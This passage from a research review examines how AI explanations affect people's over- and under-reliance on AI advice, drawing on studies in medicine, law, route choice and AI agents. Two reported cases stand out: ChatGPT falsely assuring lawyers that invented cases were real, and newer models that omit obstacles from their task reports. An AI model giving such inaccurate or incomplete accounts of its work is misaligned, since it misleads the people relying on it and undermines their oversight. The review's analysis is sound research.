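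| 4, no warning | 397 | People saw the prediction, then gave their own | Smaller corrections (p < .001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, with a message about the unusual number of rooms | No significant difference (p = .996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the model's workings took up attention people would otherwise have given to the apartment. The last three rows fit this well. People who had already priced the apartment themselves had a chance to notice the odd number of bathrooms, and others saw a warning about it.

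The idea that complex explanations impress people fits the results less well than the idea that they overload people. If people had been impressed by seeing a model's workings, they should also have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments. But people who saw the workings of the two-feature model followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model when they saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature model's workings said they were slightly more confident in its predictions in the first experiment, but not in the second.

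"Overload" may still be the wrong word. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so people had just three numbers to take in, an amount per bathroom, an amount per square foot and a constant. The researchers had dropped the eight-feature version because the number of features seemed to have no strong effect on whether people caught mistakes. If the volume of detail caused the problem, eight amounts should have done more harm than two. Perhaps a few prominent numbers distracted people from the apartment, or led them to do the sum instead of judging the price.

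In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight amounts relied too little on the model for ordinary apartments. They strayed further from its predictions than the other groups and made larger errors, because the model was usually better than they were. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but finding the same pattern twice makes it more credible. Too much detail can apparently make people worse at using good advice as well as bad.

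### Longer answers and higher confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that complex explanations impress people. In the study, 301 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all released by 2024. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were.

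Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants could reasonably have expected a chatbot to do better.

The test of length doesn't have this problem, because different people saw the same question with explanations of different lengths. The 179 people in this part of the study saw long explanations, short ones, or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones. Short explanations made people more confident than bare statements did, and long ones made them more confident still.

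The extra confidence did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would rate the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers found moderate evidence that length made no difference to this result. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78% on the same measure, so it contained useful information that did not reach the participants.

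We would expect this pattern if complex explanations impress people. Overload could not have made people much less accurate, because they were barely better than chance even with a nine-word statement. Most knew too little about the subjects to catch mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

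Steyvers and colleagues call the effect a "length bias", but the long explanations also contained more reasons, and participants understandably found three reasons more convincing than one. Their mistake was to treat the number of reasons as evidence when the models could produce reasons just as easily for wrong answers. Participants in the Cologne forecasting study may have made a similar inference when they gave a forecast more weight after learning that it came from a neural network.

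People were also much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, though, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Honest wording helps people who are too impressed by an explanation, but it would do little for someone overwhelmed by its detail.

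### A long explanation for a slower route

A long explanation can be true and still be useless. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. Participants chose a route, saw an agent recommend one that was typically slower, and chose again. One agent gave an exhaustive explanation that discussed distance optimisation, topography and the timing of traffic signals in general terms. The explanation contained nothing false, but it also contained nothing specific about the route.

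This agent changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, as did one that compared its route only with worse ones. An agent that gave formulas for travel time changed their choices 15% of the time, and one that flattered the user did so 18% of the time. When the researchers asked people which agent they would install in their car, 40% picked the exhaustive one, more than any other.

Masters and colleagues designed the long text to exploit information overload, but it seems more likely that the text impressed people. The travel times were on the map, so people could see that the recommended route was slower without searching the text. They may have thought the agent had considered traffic or hills that the map left out. Overloaded people would also have little reason to want more explanations like it in their car.

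An agent that gave no explicit explanation changed only 10.7% of choices. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the agent also listed the routes in a table ranked by speed, which made the slower route easy to spot. The study also didn't test a short version of the exhaustive explanation. Technical detail doesn't always impress people, since the formulas persuaded few of them. The exhaustive text may have worked because it named things that drivers care about.

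### Short, medium and long answers

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a moderate length works best. The researchers gave 24 professionals, from fields such as finance and healthcare, 15 questions based on a well-known test of critical thinking. One was whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. Each question came with GPT-5's step-by-step analysis and conclusion, and participants judged whether the response was correct. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the 15 responses.

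The first two columns below give the paper's estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. Discrimination follows from them.

| Length of response | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | −4.0 points |
| Medium | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 35.3 points |
| Long | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) | 10.2 points |

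People caught more than half of the mistakes in medium-length responses, but only about a quarter of those in short ones and under a third of those in long ones. This pattern fits the view that there is a right amount of explanation.

The evidence for the curve is weak. The intervals for wrong responses are wide and overlap. More seriously, each question had a response of only one length, and the researchers sorted the responses into three length groups afterwards. There were only seven wrong responses, so each group had two or three on average. One obvious mistake among the medium-length ones could have produced most of the peak. The analysis allowed for differences in question difficulty, but it can't reliably separate difficulty from length with so few wrong responses.

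The responses were also short, from 42 to 150 words. Few professionals would find 150 words overwhelming, so the low score for long responses is poor evidence of overload. The kind of mistake may matter more than length. The researchers left GPT-5's reasoning intact and reversed its conclusion, so a reader had to notice that the last line contradicted the rest. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Many mistakes in real answers come earlier, and the conclusion follows from them, so there is no contradiction to notice.

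### Reading a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces can run to many pages, which makes them a more natural test of overload. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people trying to diagnose errors in traces said many traces were too long, repetitive and badly structured. They had particular trouble when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. One person also complained that a trace had no summary. These complaints describe overload, but they don't show how many errors people missed because of it.

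In the study by Palod and colleagues, high-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science problems. One group saw the model's full trace, and another saw arguments for and against the answer. The rates are again calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
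| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% | 12.5 points |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People who saw the full trace judged answers slightly better than those who saw the summary, whereas they should have done worse if length overloaded them. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, which fits poorly with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. But the differences in how well people told right answers from wrong ones could again be due to chance, so the study does not strongly support either that conclusion or the opposite one.

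People called the trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for an argument written afterwards to defend the answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time when they found it helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't. Unhelpful traces therefore went with more rejection, not blind acceptance. However, people gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

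#### The layout of the reasoning

A newer study compared ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for errors in reasoning about arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. The researchers had planted one error in some of the examples and left the others correct. Four of their six formats show the main result:

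| Format | Favourite format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

People found errors most reliably in plain steps. With a plan or template, readers also have to match each part of it to the solution, which could overload them. These formats seem to have made people miss real errors and suspect correct reasoning, so they could contribute to both kinds of misuse.

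Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred the formats that helped them less, but preferences for the plan and the plain steps differed by only two votes out of 50. The rates for finding errors are also uncertain because each is based on roughly 25 judgments or fewer. The formats differed in length and wording as well as structure. The examples averaged fewer than four steps, so the study provides little evidence about traces that fill several screens.

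#### Missing steps and confident wording

Some flaws in an explanation are hard to spot, whatever its length. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each saw one AI moral verdict on a picture and a short scenario. The verdict came with step-by-step reasoning that was either sound or contained one planted flaw. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69.0% of people said it contained an error, compared with 66.3% when it included an invented detail and only 39.4% when it left out a necessary step. Since 15.5% also reported an error in sound reasoning, a missing step raised error reports by only about 24 points.

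The umbrella forecast has this kind of flaw. Even if every figure in the forty-page printout were accurate, the manager would still have to notice that it never mentions the rival. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in explanations that six AI models wrote without planted errors. The same models were worse at detecting missing steps than the other two flaws, so asking another AI to check the explanation may not solve the problem.

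The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The edits changed only a few words, so this comes close to testing whether an explanation impresses people when the amount of text stays the same.

Confident wording did not raise people's trust or their agreement with the verdict, as it should have if it impressed them. The averages for tone also seem to include the sound examples, since the average for the flawed ones alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors.

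People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning. Those who noticed a flaw reported much less agreement and trust. But Park and colleagues measured whether people spotted bad reasoning, which differs from rejecting bad advice because a moral verdict can be right even if the argument for it is flawed.

The content of a chatbot's visible reasoning may also shape how people see the chatbot, even if nobody checks the reasoning. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot that displayed its "thinking". When the thoughts emphasised expertise, people saw the chatbot as trustworthy and competent. When the thoughts emphasised emotional support, they saw it as warm and caring. The study measured only people's perceptions.

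### Length apart from content

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that more text need not increase over-reliance. Participants judged AI-generated answers, 70% of which were right, with one of three kinds of help: a full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation. Each group had about 54 people. The full-document group reported the highest workload but caught far more wrong answers than the explanation group (p < .001). The retrieved-passages group also caught far more wrong answers than the explanation group.

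A full document is more tiring to read than a language model's explanation, but it contains evidence that can contradict the answer, while the explanation usually supports the answer even when it is wrong. High workload and high over-reliance therefore don't have to occur together, although a simple overload account would suggest that they do. The first convoy experiment also suggests this, because extra detail increased over-reliance without increasing reported workload.

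Detail can still burden people who are trying to learn. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people how to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Short explanations written by experts helped people who started out stronger. Explanations generated with language models gave no advantage over learning from examples alone, even though AI judges had rated them above the hand-written templates used in earlier studies. The researchers suspect that the generated explanations were too complex for the task. The results are exploratory and concern learning, so they don't show whether the longer explanations would have led to misuse.

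There is better evidence that long explanations from language models impress people than that they overload them. Across a large set of questions, longer text raised people's confidence without improving their judgment, and a long but empty explanation persuaded many drivers to take a slower route. The stronger single study supports overload, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the effect and then removed it with a warning. But that study shows that a few numbers can draw attention away from an unusual case, not that people miss more mistakes as detail increases.

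The length of an explanation itself seems to matter mainly by making people more confident, but this is uncertain because no study here compared the same reasons with and without padding. Whether people catch mistakes appears to depend more on what the text contains. Cutting the forty-page printout to one page might make the shop manager less impressed by the forecast, but it would help them find the flaw only if that page stated that the forecast used nothing but past sales.

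## Consequences in medicine, law and work with AI agents

If the shop manager accepts a bad forecast, the shop loses some money on unsold umbrellas. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, and a lawyer who cites an invented precedent can face sanctions. To assess such misuse, researchers have to measure how much worse people do with wrong advice and how much of that difference depends on the explanation.

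### Biased predictions in the hospital

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured both in a 2023 randomised study in the medical journal JAMA. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions, which were systematically biased for three of the six. About half the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

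| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | – |
| Standard prediction | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard prediction, explained | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased prediction | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased prediction, explained | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of the interval, explanations would have prevented less than two-thirds of the loss. The wrong advice itself probably caused most of the loss, with or without an explanation.

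In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to tell them. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced a prediction. The clinician still has to work out whether that patch is a good reason for the diagnosis. But there is no sign that the explanations persuaded clinicians to accept more of the biased advice, which we would expect if explanations worked mainly as arguments.

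### Moles and rashes

Written explanations seem more persuasive, at least to people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to judge whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An image model made a prediction for each image and got ten right and two wrong. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that mattered to the prediction, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023.

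| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful, and the extra harm was statistically significant (p = .035). When the AI was wrong, even people who saw only the prediction and its confidence lost 14.6 points. The written explanation added 6.5 points, a little under a third of the total loss.

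GPT-4V had to justify whatever the image model predicted. In one case, the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. This was true, but a layperson could not know that some harmless moles also have halves that don't match.

At this level of AI accuracy, written explanations still raised average accuracy. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, for every 1,000 images people would get about 40 more right when the AI was right and about 11 more wrong when it was wrong. Whether the gain outweighs the added errors depends on which images are affected. Most of the overall benefit of AI advice came from harmless moles, where a right answer spares someone needless worry, whereas a missed melanoma can be fatal.

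According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The account describes patients who come to the doctor convinced of an AI system's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to talk them out of it before treating the real problem. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens.

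#### Were the doctors immune?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each image themselves. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points, and wrong advice barely lowered it with any of the four displays. The researchers conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians.

However, the doctors had very little accuracy to lose, because without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who swapped a wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis had over-relied on the AI, but their score stayed the same. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence that expertise protects against over-reliance. More of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right. This measure can also mislead, because it doesn't separate people who followed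 the AI blindly from people who couldn't have diagnosed the two or three cases the AI got wrong, even without its advice.

The doctors' resistance also seemed to depend on whether they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. When they saw it first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points among those with written explanations. This was the largest increase for any display.

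Clinicians did best with the prediction alone, as Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. But the 8-point gap between that display and the written explanation could easily be due to chance (p = .268 in the 2025 version of the paper).

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is severe over-reliance, but the experiment compared right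 suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show what an explanation would have changed.

### Radiologists with a list or a line of reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. The first kind of output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third gave step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

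| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first choice right | Wrong first choice followed | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25.0–30.6% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 63.3–80.0% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher one for wrong diagnoses with a wrong explanation.

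Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Part of the advantage of the group that saw the reasoning came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. On cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit, though there were few such cases.

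The list of five is the more worrying result, because radiologists followed many more wrong diagnoses with it than with the reasoning. Length can't explain the difference, since the list averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189. The researchers suspect that the five options looked like a complete set, which discouraged radiologists from considering others. But the wrong diagnoses differed between groups, and those at the top of the lists may have been more plausible.

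### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical chatbots now show their sources, which should make their answers easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from Meta, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own.

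Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. What they did when they disagreed with the system depended heavily on what they thought of its citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Took the AI's answer when it was right | Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
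| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians showed both kinds of misuse. Those who saw no support for the AI's advice rejected two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes, while those who saw support gave up most of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong.

It was reasonable to pay attention to the citations. The system's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought the citations supported it, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. A doctor who follows well-supported answers will usually be right, but is unlikely to catch the rare wrong answer whose cited passage is about the right disease but doesn't settle the question.

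The citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians rated them after seeing the system's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it in the citations. The figure of 15 out of 23 also rests on very few decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic.

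### Good advice that doctors reject

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI systems that give a second opinion, in which under-use was more common and more consequential than over-reliance, although over-reliance gets most of the attention in medicine. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and heavily on their own judgment. In the paper's own pilot study, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones.

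The balance between the two errors therefore varies with the people and the task. Radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues would have done better, on average, if they had accepted all of GPT-4's advice. Explanations can also change the balance. In the 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues, selective explanations led practitioners to reject correct suggestions.

In the most realistic of these studies, doctors resisted unsafe advice fairly well. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. An AI screen recommended doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, and the physicians were asked whether they would stop the AI from giving each dose automatically. They said they would stop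 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

Those rates give a discrimination of 54 points, higher than in almost any other experiment so far. The explanations probably contributed little to this. Every case included them, so there was no comparison without them, and eye-tracking data from half of the physicians showed that they looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The unsafe doses were also so extreme that an intensive-care doctor could recognise them without reading an explanation. Slightly wrong doses would be harder to detect.

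### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a US court sanctioned New York lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Sarkar notes the less familiar fact that the lawyers did try to check. One asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT said it was, and that the lawyer could look it up in Westlaw or LexisNexis, two legal databases. It gave a similar assurance about the other cases. The firm later said it had not believed that the technology "could be making up cases out of whole cloth".

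This check had almost no chance of revealing the mistake, because the system that gave the assurance had also invented the case. A search of either database would have revealed it in minutes. Since checking was quick and the stakes were high, the cost-benefit account suggests that the lawyers must have thought an invented case very unlikely. A confident assurance that named two respected databases could well have strengthened that belief.

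The episode shows over-reliance with real consequences, but not how much ChatGPT's assurances contributed to it. The lawyers had already taken the cases from ChatGPT before they asked it about them. If it had refused to vouch for the cases, they might have looked them up, or they might have filed the brief anyway. They may also have been short of time or too trusting of computers in general.

Counting more cases of invented citations can show that the problem persists or grows, but not how likely a lawyer is to miss one. Court records contain the invented citations that somebody noticed. They omit the ones that lawyers caught before filing and the number of briefs that lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. Under-reliance is even harder to detect from court records, since judges don't hear about a useful precedent that a lawyer ignored because a chatbot had suggested it.

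### Reports and plans from AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task instead of only giving advice about it. Suppose the shop manager asks an agent to work out how many umbrellas the shop needs and order them. The manager may have to approve a plan before the agent starts, and will get a report when it finishes. Over-reliance means approving a flawed plan or trusting the report when the work went wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting a sound plan or redoing work that was fine.

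An agent writes its plan before it knows what obstacles it will meet, so a plan that looks sensible can still fail. The manager can check whether "average the past sales, then place the order" suits the purpose, but not whether the sales records are complete. Any flaw in the plan is also likely to be a missing step, the kind of flaw that people noticed least in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

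A manager who gets a forecast can see all of the advice, but an agent's work may be spread over files, emails and a supplier's website, and the user often reads only the agent's report. That report is both the claim that the job is done and the explanation of how it was done. To check it, the user has to look at the work itself, and by then any order the agent placed may be hard to cancel.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), 31 people used two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, for simple tasks. They mostly succeeded and were generally impressed. But the agents presumed users' trust without earning it, were poor at assessing their own abilities, and overwhelmed users with too much communication. A user can evidently get too much text from an agent and still not learn what they need to judge its work. The study was about usability, so it doesn't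 report how often people accepted bad work or rejected good work.

Newer models can fail to tell users about problems that affected their work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

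The user can't tell that such a report is too simple. Participants in the Cologne forecasting experiments knew that the forecast was only an average, and many used it less for that reason. But if last autumn's sales file is missing and the agent averages the other nine years without saying that one is missing, it would still report "Ordered 1,000 umbrellas, based on average autumn sales", and the manager would have no reason to doubt it.

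Checking an agent's work takes much longer when its reports leave out problems. In a made-up example, an agent completes 100 tasks and meets a serious obstacle in ten of them. If it mentions all ten, the user can find every problem by checking those ten tasks, which takes 50 minutes at five minutes each. If it mentions only six, the other four are hidden among 94 reports that look equally sound, and few people would spend the extra eight hours or so needed to check them all.

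OpenAI's tests measured what the models reported, not how people responded. A programmer might discover a missing file as soon as the software fails to run, while a manager may never learn that a sales average left out a year. Such omissions could lead people to over-rely on the models, but how often this happens is unknown.

### Grading the evidence for "severe"

| Evidence | How severe the misuse was | What the explanation contributed |
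|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments on biased hospital predictions and skin images | Large losses of accuracy on test cases | Leaving it out made little difference for clinicians; a written one made laypeople's losses about 45% larger than with the prediction alone |
| Randomised experiment with radiologists | Up to 80% of wrong diagnoses followed | Suggestive, because the advice also differed between groups |
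| Physicians' ratings of citations | Most right answers given up when a citation seemed to support a wrong one | Suggestive, because the researchers didn't vary the citations and the numbers are small |
| The New York court case | Real sanctions, but no rate of error | Unknown |
| AI agents' reports | Omissions measured, but not users' mistakes | Unknown |

The experiments show that wrong advice can severely impair a person's judgment. They provide much less evidence that the explanation caused the harm. The clearest harm from an explanation came from a fluent paragraph, not from a missing or overlong explanation.

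None of the medical experiments followed real patients, so "severe" here refers to wrong answers rather than injuries. In a hospital, a colleague or a further test might catch the mistake before it affects the patient. But a tired doctor at the end of a shift might do worse than a volunteer who has 12 images to review and no patients waiting.

The tests also contained far more wrong advice than a good system should give. If an inexperienced mammogram reader's accuracy falls by 60 percentage points on wrong suggestions, it falls by 18 points overall when 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment. When 1% are wrong, it falls by 0.6 points, or about 60 extra misread mammograms per 10,000. Researchers would have to randomise the explanations in a working clinic and follow the patients to learn how many of those mistakes lead to a missed cancer or a needless biopsy.

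## Choosing and testing the explanation a system shows

Written explanations helped students catch mistakes on logic questions but made wrong advice about moles more harmful, so average results are a poor guide to what a particular system should show. The people who build or buy an AI system need to test it with its own users, including on cases it gets wrong. Suppose the company that makes the forecasting software is deciding what to show shop managers next to a forecast.

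### Starting with the advice alone

The company first needs to know how managers treat forecasts that come without an explanation. It can choose past autumns with known sales, have the software forecast each one from the data available at the time, and ask managers to accept or reject the forecasts. Some of the forecasts have to be wrong, and the errors should be ones the software actually made, because managers may notice invented errors more easily. Another group should work without forecasts, to show how often managers make mistakes on their own.

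Suppose managers accept 60% of wrong forecasts, and the company wants to know whether a new display lowers that to 50%. For each display, it needs this many judgments of wrong forecasts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the answer is about 385.

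If the software is right 90% of the time and the test keeps that proportion, each group would have to judge 3,850 forecasts to produce 385 judgments of wrong ones. Testers can reduce that total by making a quarter or half of the test forecasts wrong. They can then use the software's real accuracy to calculate the expected losses. But managers who notice so many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test may understate over-reliance.

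The 385 judgments also have to be independent, and judgments by the same person usually aren't. If each manager judges five wrong forecasts and the correlation between one manager's judgments is 0.2, the company needs 385 × (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 693 judgments, or 139 managers, per display. If five managers judged 77 wrong forecasts each, the same correlation would make their 385 judgments equivalent to only about 24 independent ones.

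### Showing what users can check

The next step is to sort the software's mistakes by how a manager could have noticed them. Some forecasts may have missed a new competitor that the manager knew about. A note that the forecast uses only past sales would expose those mistakes. Other forecasts may have left out a year of sales, which a list of the years used would reveal. Still others may have failed because the autumn was unusually dry, which no explanation could have revealed in advance.

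Before running a large test, the company can time a few managers making a forecast alone and checking one with the proposed explanation. If checking takes just as long, the cost-benefit account gives little reason to expect fewer mistakes.

The form of the explanation should also suit the task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations worked better on logic questions than on visual puzzles partly because logic questions are already in words. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a student has to turn the words back into shapes. They add that the two experiments also used different models and explanations, which may account for some of the difference.

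### Varying the amount for right and wrong advice

The company can then compare the forecast alone with the forecast plus a line, a paragraph or a page of explanation. Each forecast should appear in all four versions, with different managers seeing different versions. Otherwise the paragraph could look best just because it came with a forecast whose mistake was easy to spot. A fifth version, with an explanation that has no useful content, would show whether managers respond to the content or just to having an explanation.

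Testing more versions requires more people, because each comparison with the bare forecast adds another chance of a false result. If the company tests four displays and corrects for this by using a significance level of 1.25% for each comparison, it needs about 547 independent judgments of wrong forecasts per version instead of 385.

The company should also test explanations that leave part of the work to the user. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, describes a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and complete solutions reduced it further. A designer who had tested only partial solutions would have missed the more effective option.

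### Choosing by cost

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes people reject less right advice but follow more wrong advice. The expected loss per decision is

loss = share of wrong advice × over-reliance × cost of following it + share of right advice × under-reliance × cost of rejecting it

The table uses invented rates and sets the cost of rejecting right advice at 1.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
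|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 60% | 75% |
| Right advice rejected | 20% | 5% |
| Expected loss if following wrong advice costs 10 | 0.78 | 0.795 |
| Expected loss if following wrong advice costs 5 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Showing the advice alone is slightly better when the stakes are higher, and adding the explanation is better when they are lower, even though users behave the same way in both cases. On yes-or-no questions, the explanation would raise accuracy from 76% to 88%, so a company that looked only at accuracy would include it whatever the stakes.

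The two displays are equally good when following wrong advice costs nine times as much as rejecting right advice:

break-even cost ratio = (0.9 × fall in under-reliance) / (0.1 × rise in over-reliance) = (0.9 × 15) / (0.1 × 15) = 9

A company often can't say exactly how much worse one mistake is than the other, but it may be confident that the ratio is well above or below nine.

The company shouldn't read too much into small differences in expected loss, and should treat 0.78 and 0.795 as a tie. With 385 judgments of wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points. At the higher stakes, an error of that size changes expected loss by 0.05, more than three times the gap between the two figures.

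The calculation should also include reading time. If rejecting a right forecast costs the shop £10, the explanation's advantage of 0.06 at the lower stakes is worth 60p per decision. For a manager whose time is worth £30 an hour, 72 seconds of reading would cancel that gain.

### Measuring after release

The best display can change after release. If the software's accuracy falls to 80%, the break-even ratio falls from nine to four. If accepting a wrong forecast is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, an explanation that was worth showing before the drop would now do slightly more harm than good, with an expected loss of 0.79 compared with 0.76 for the forecast alone.

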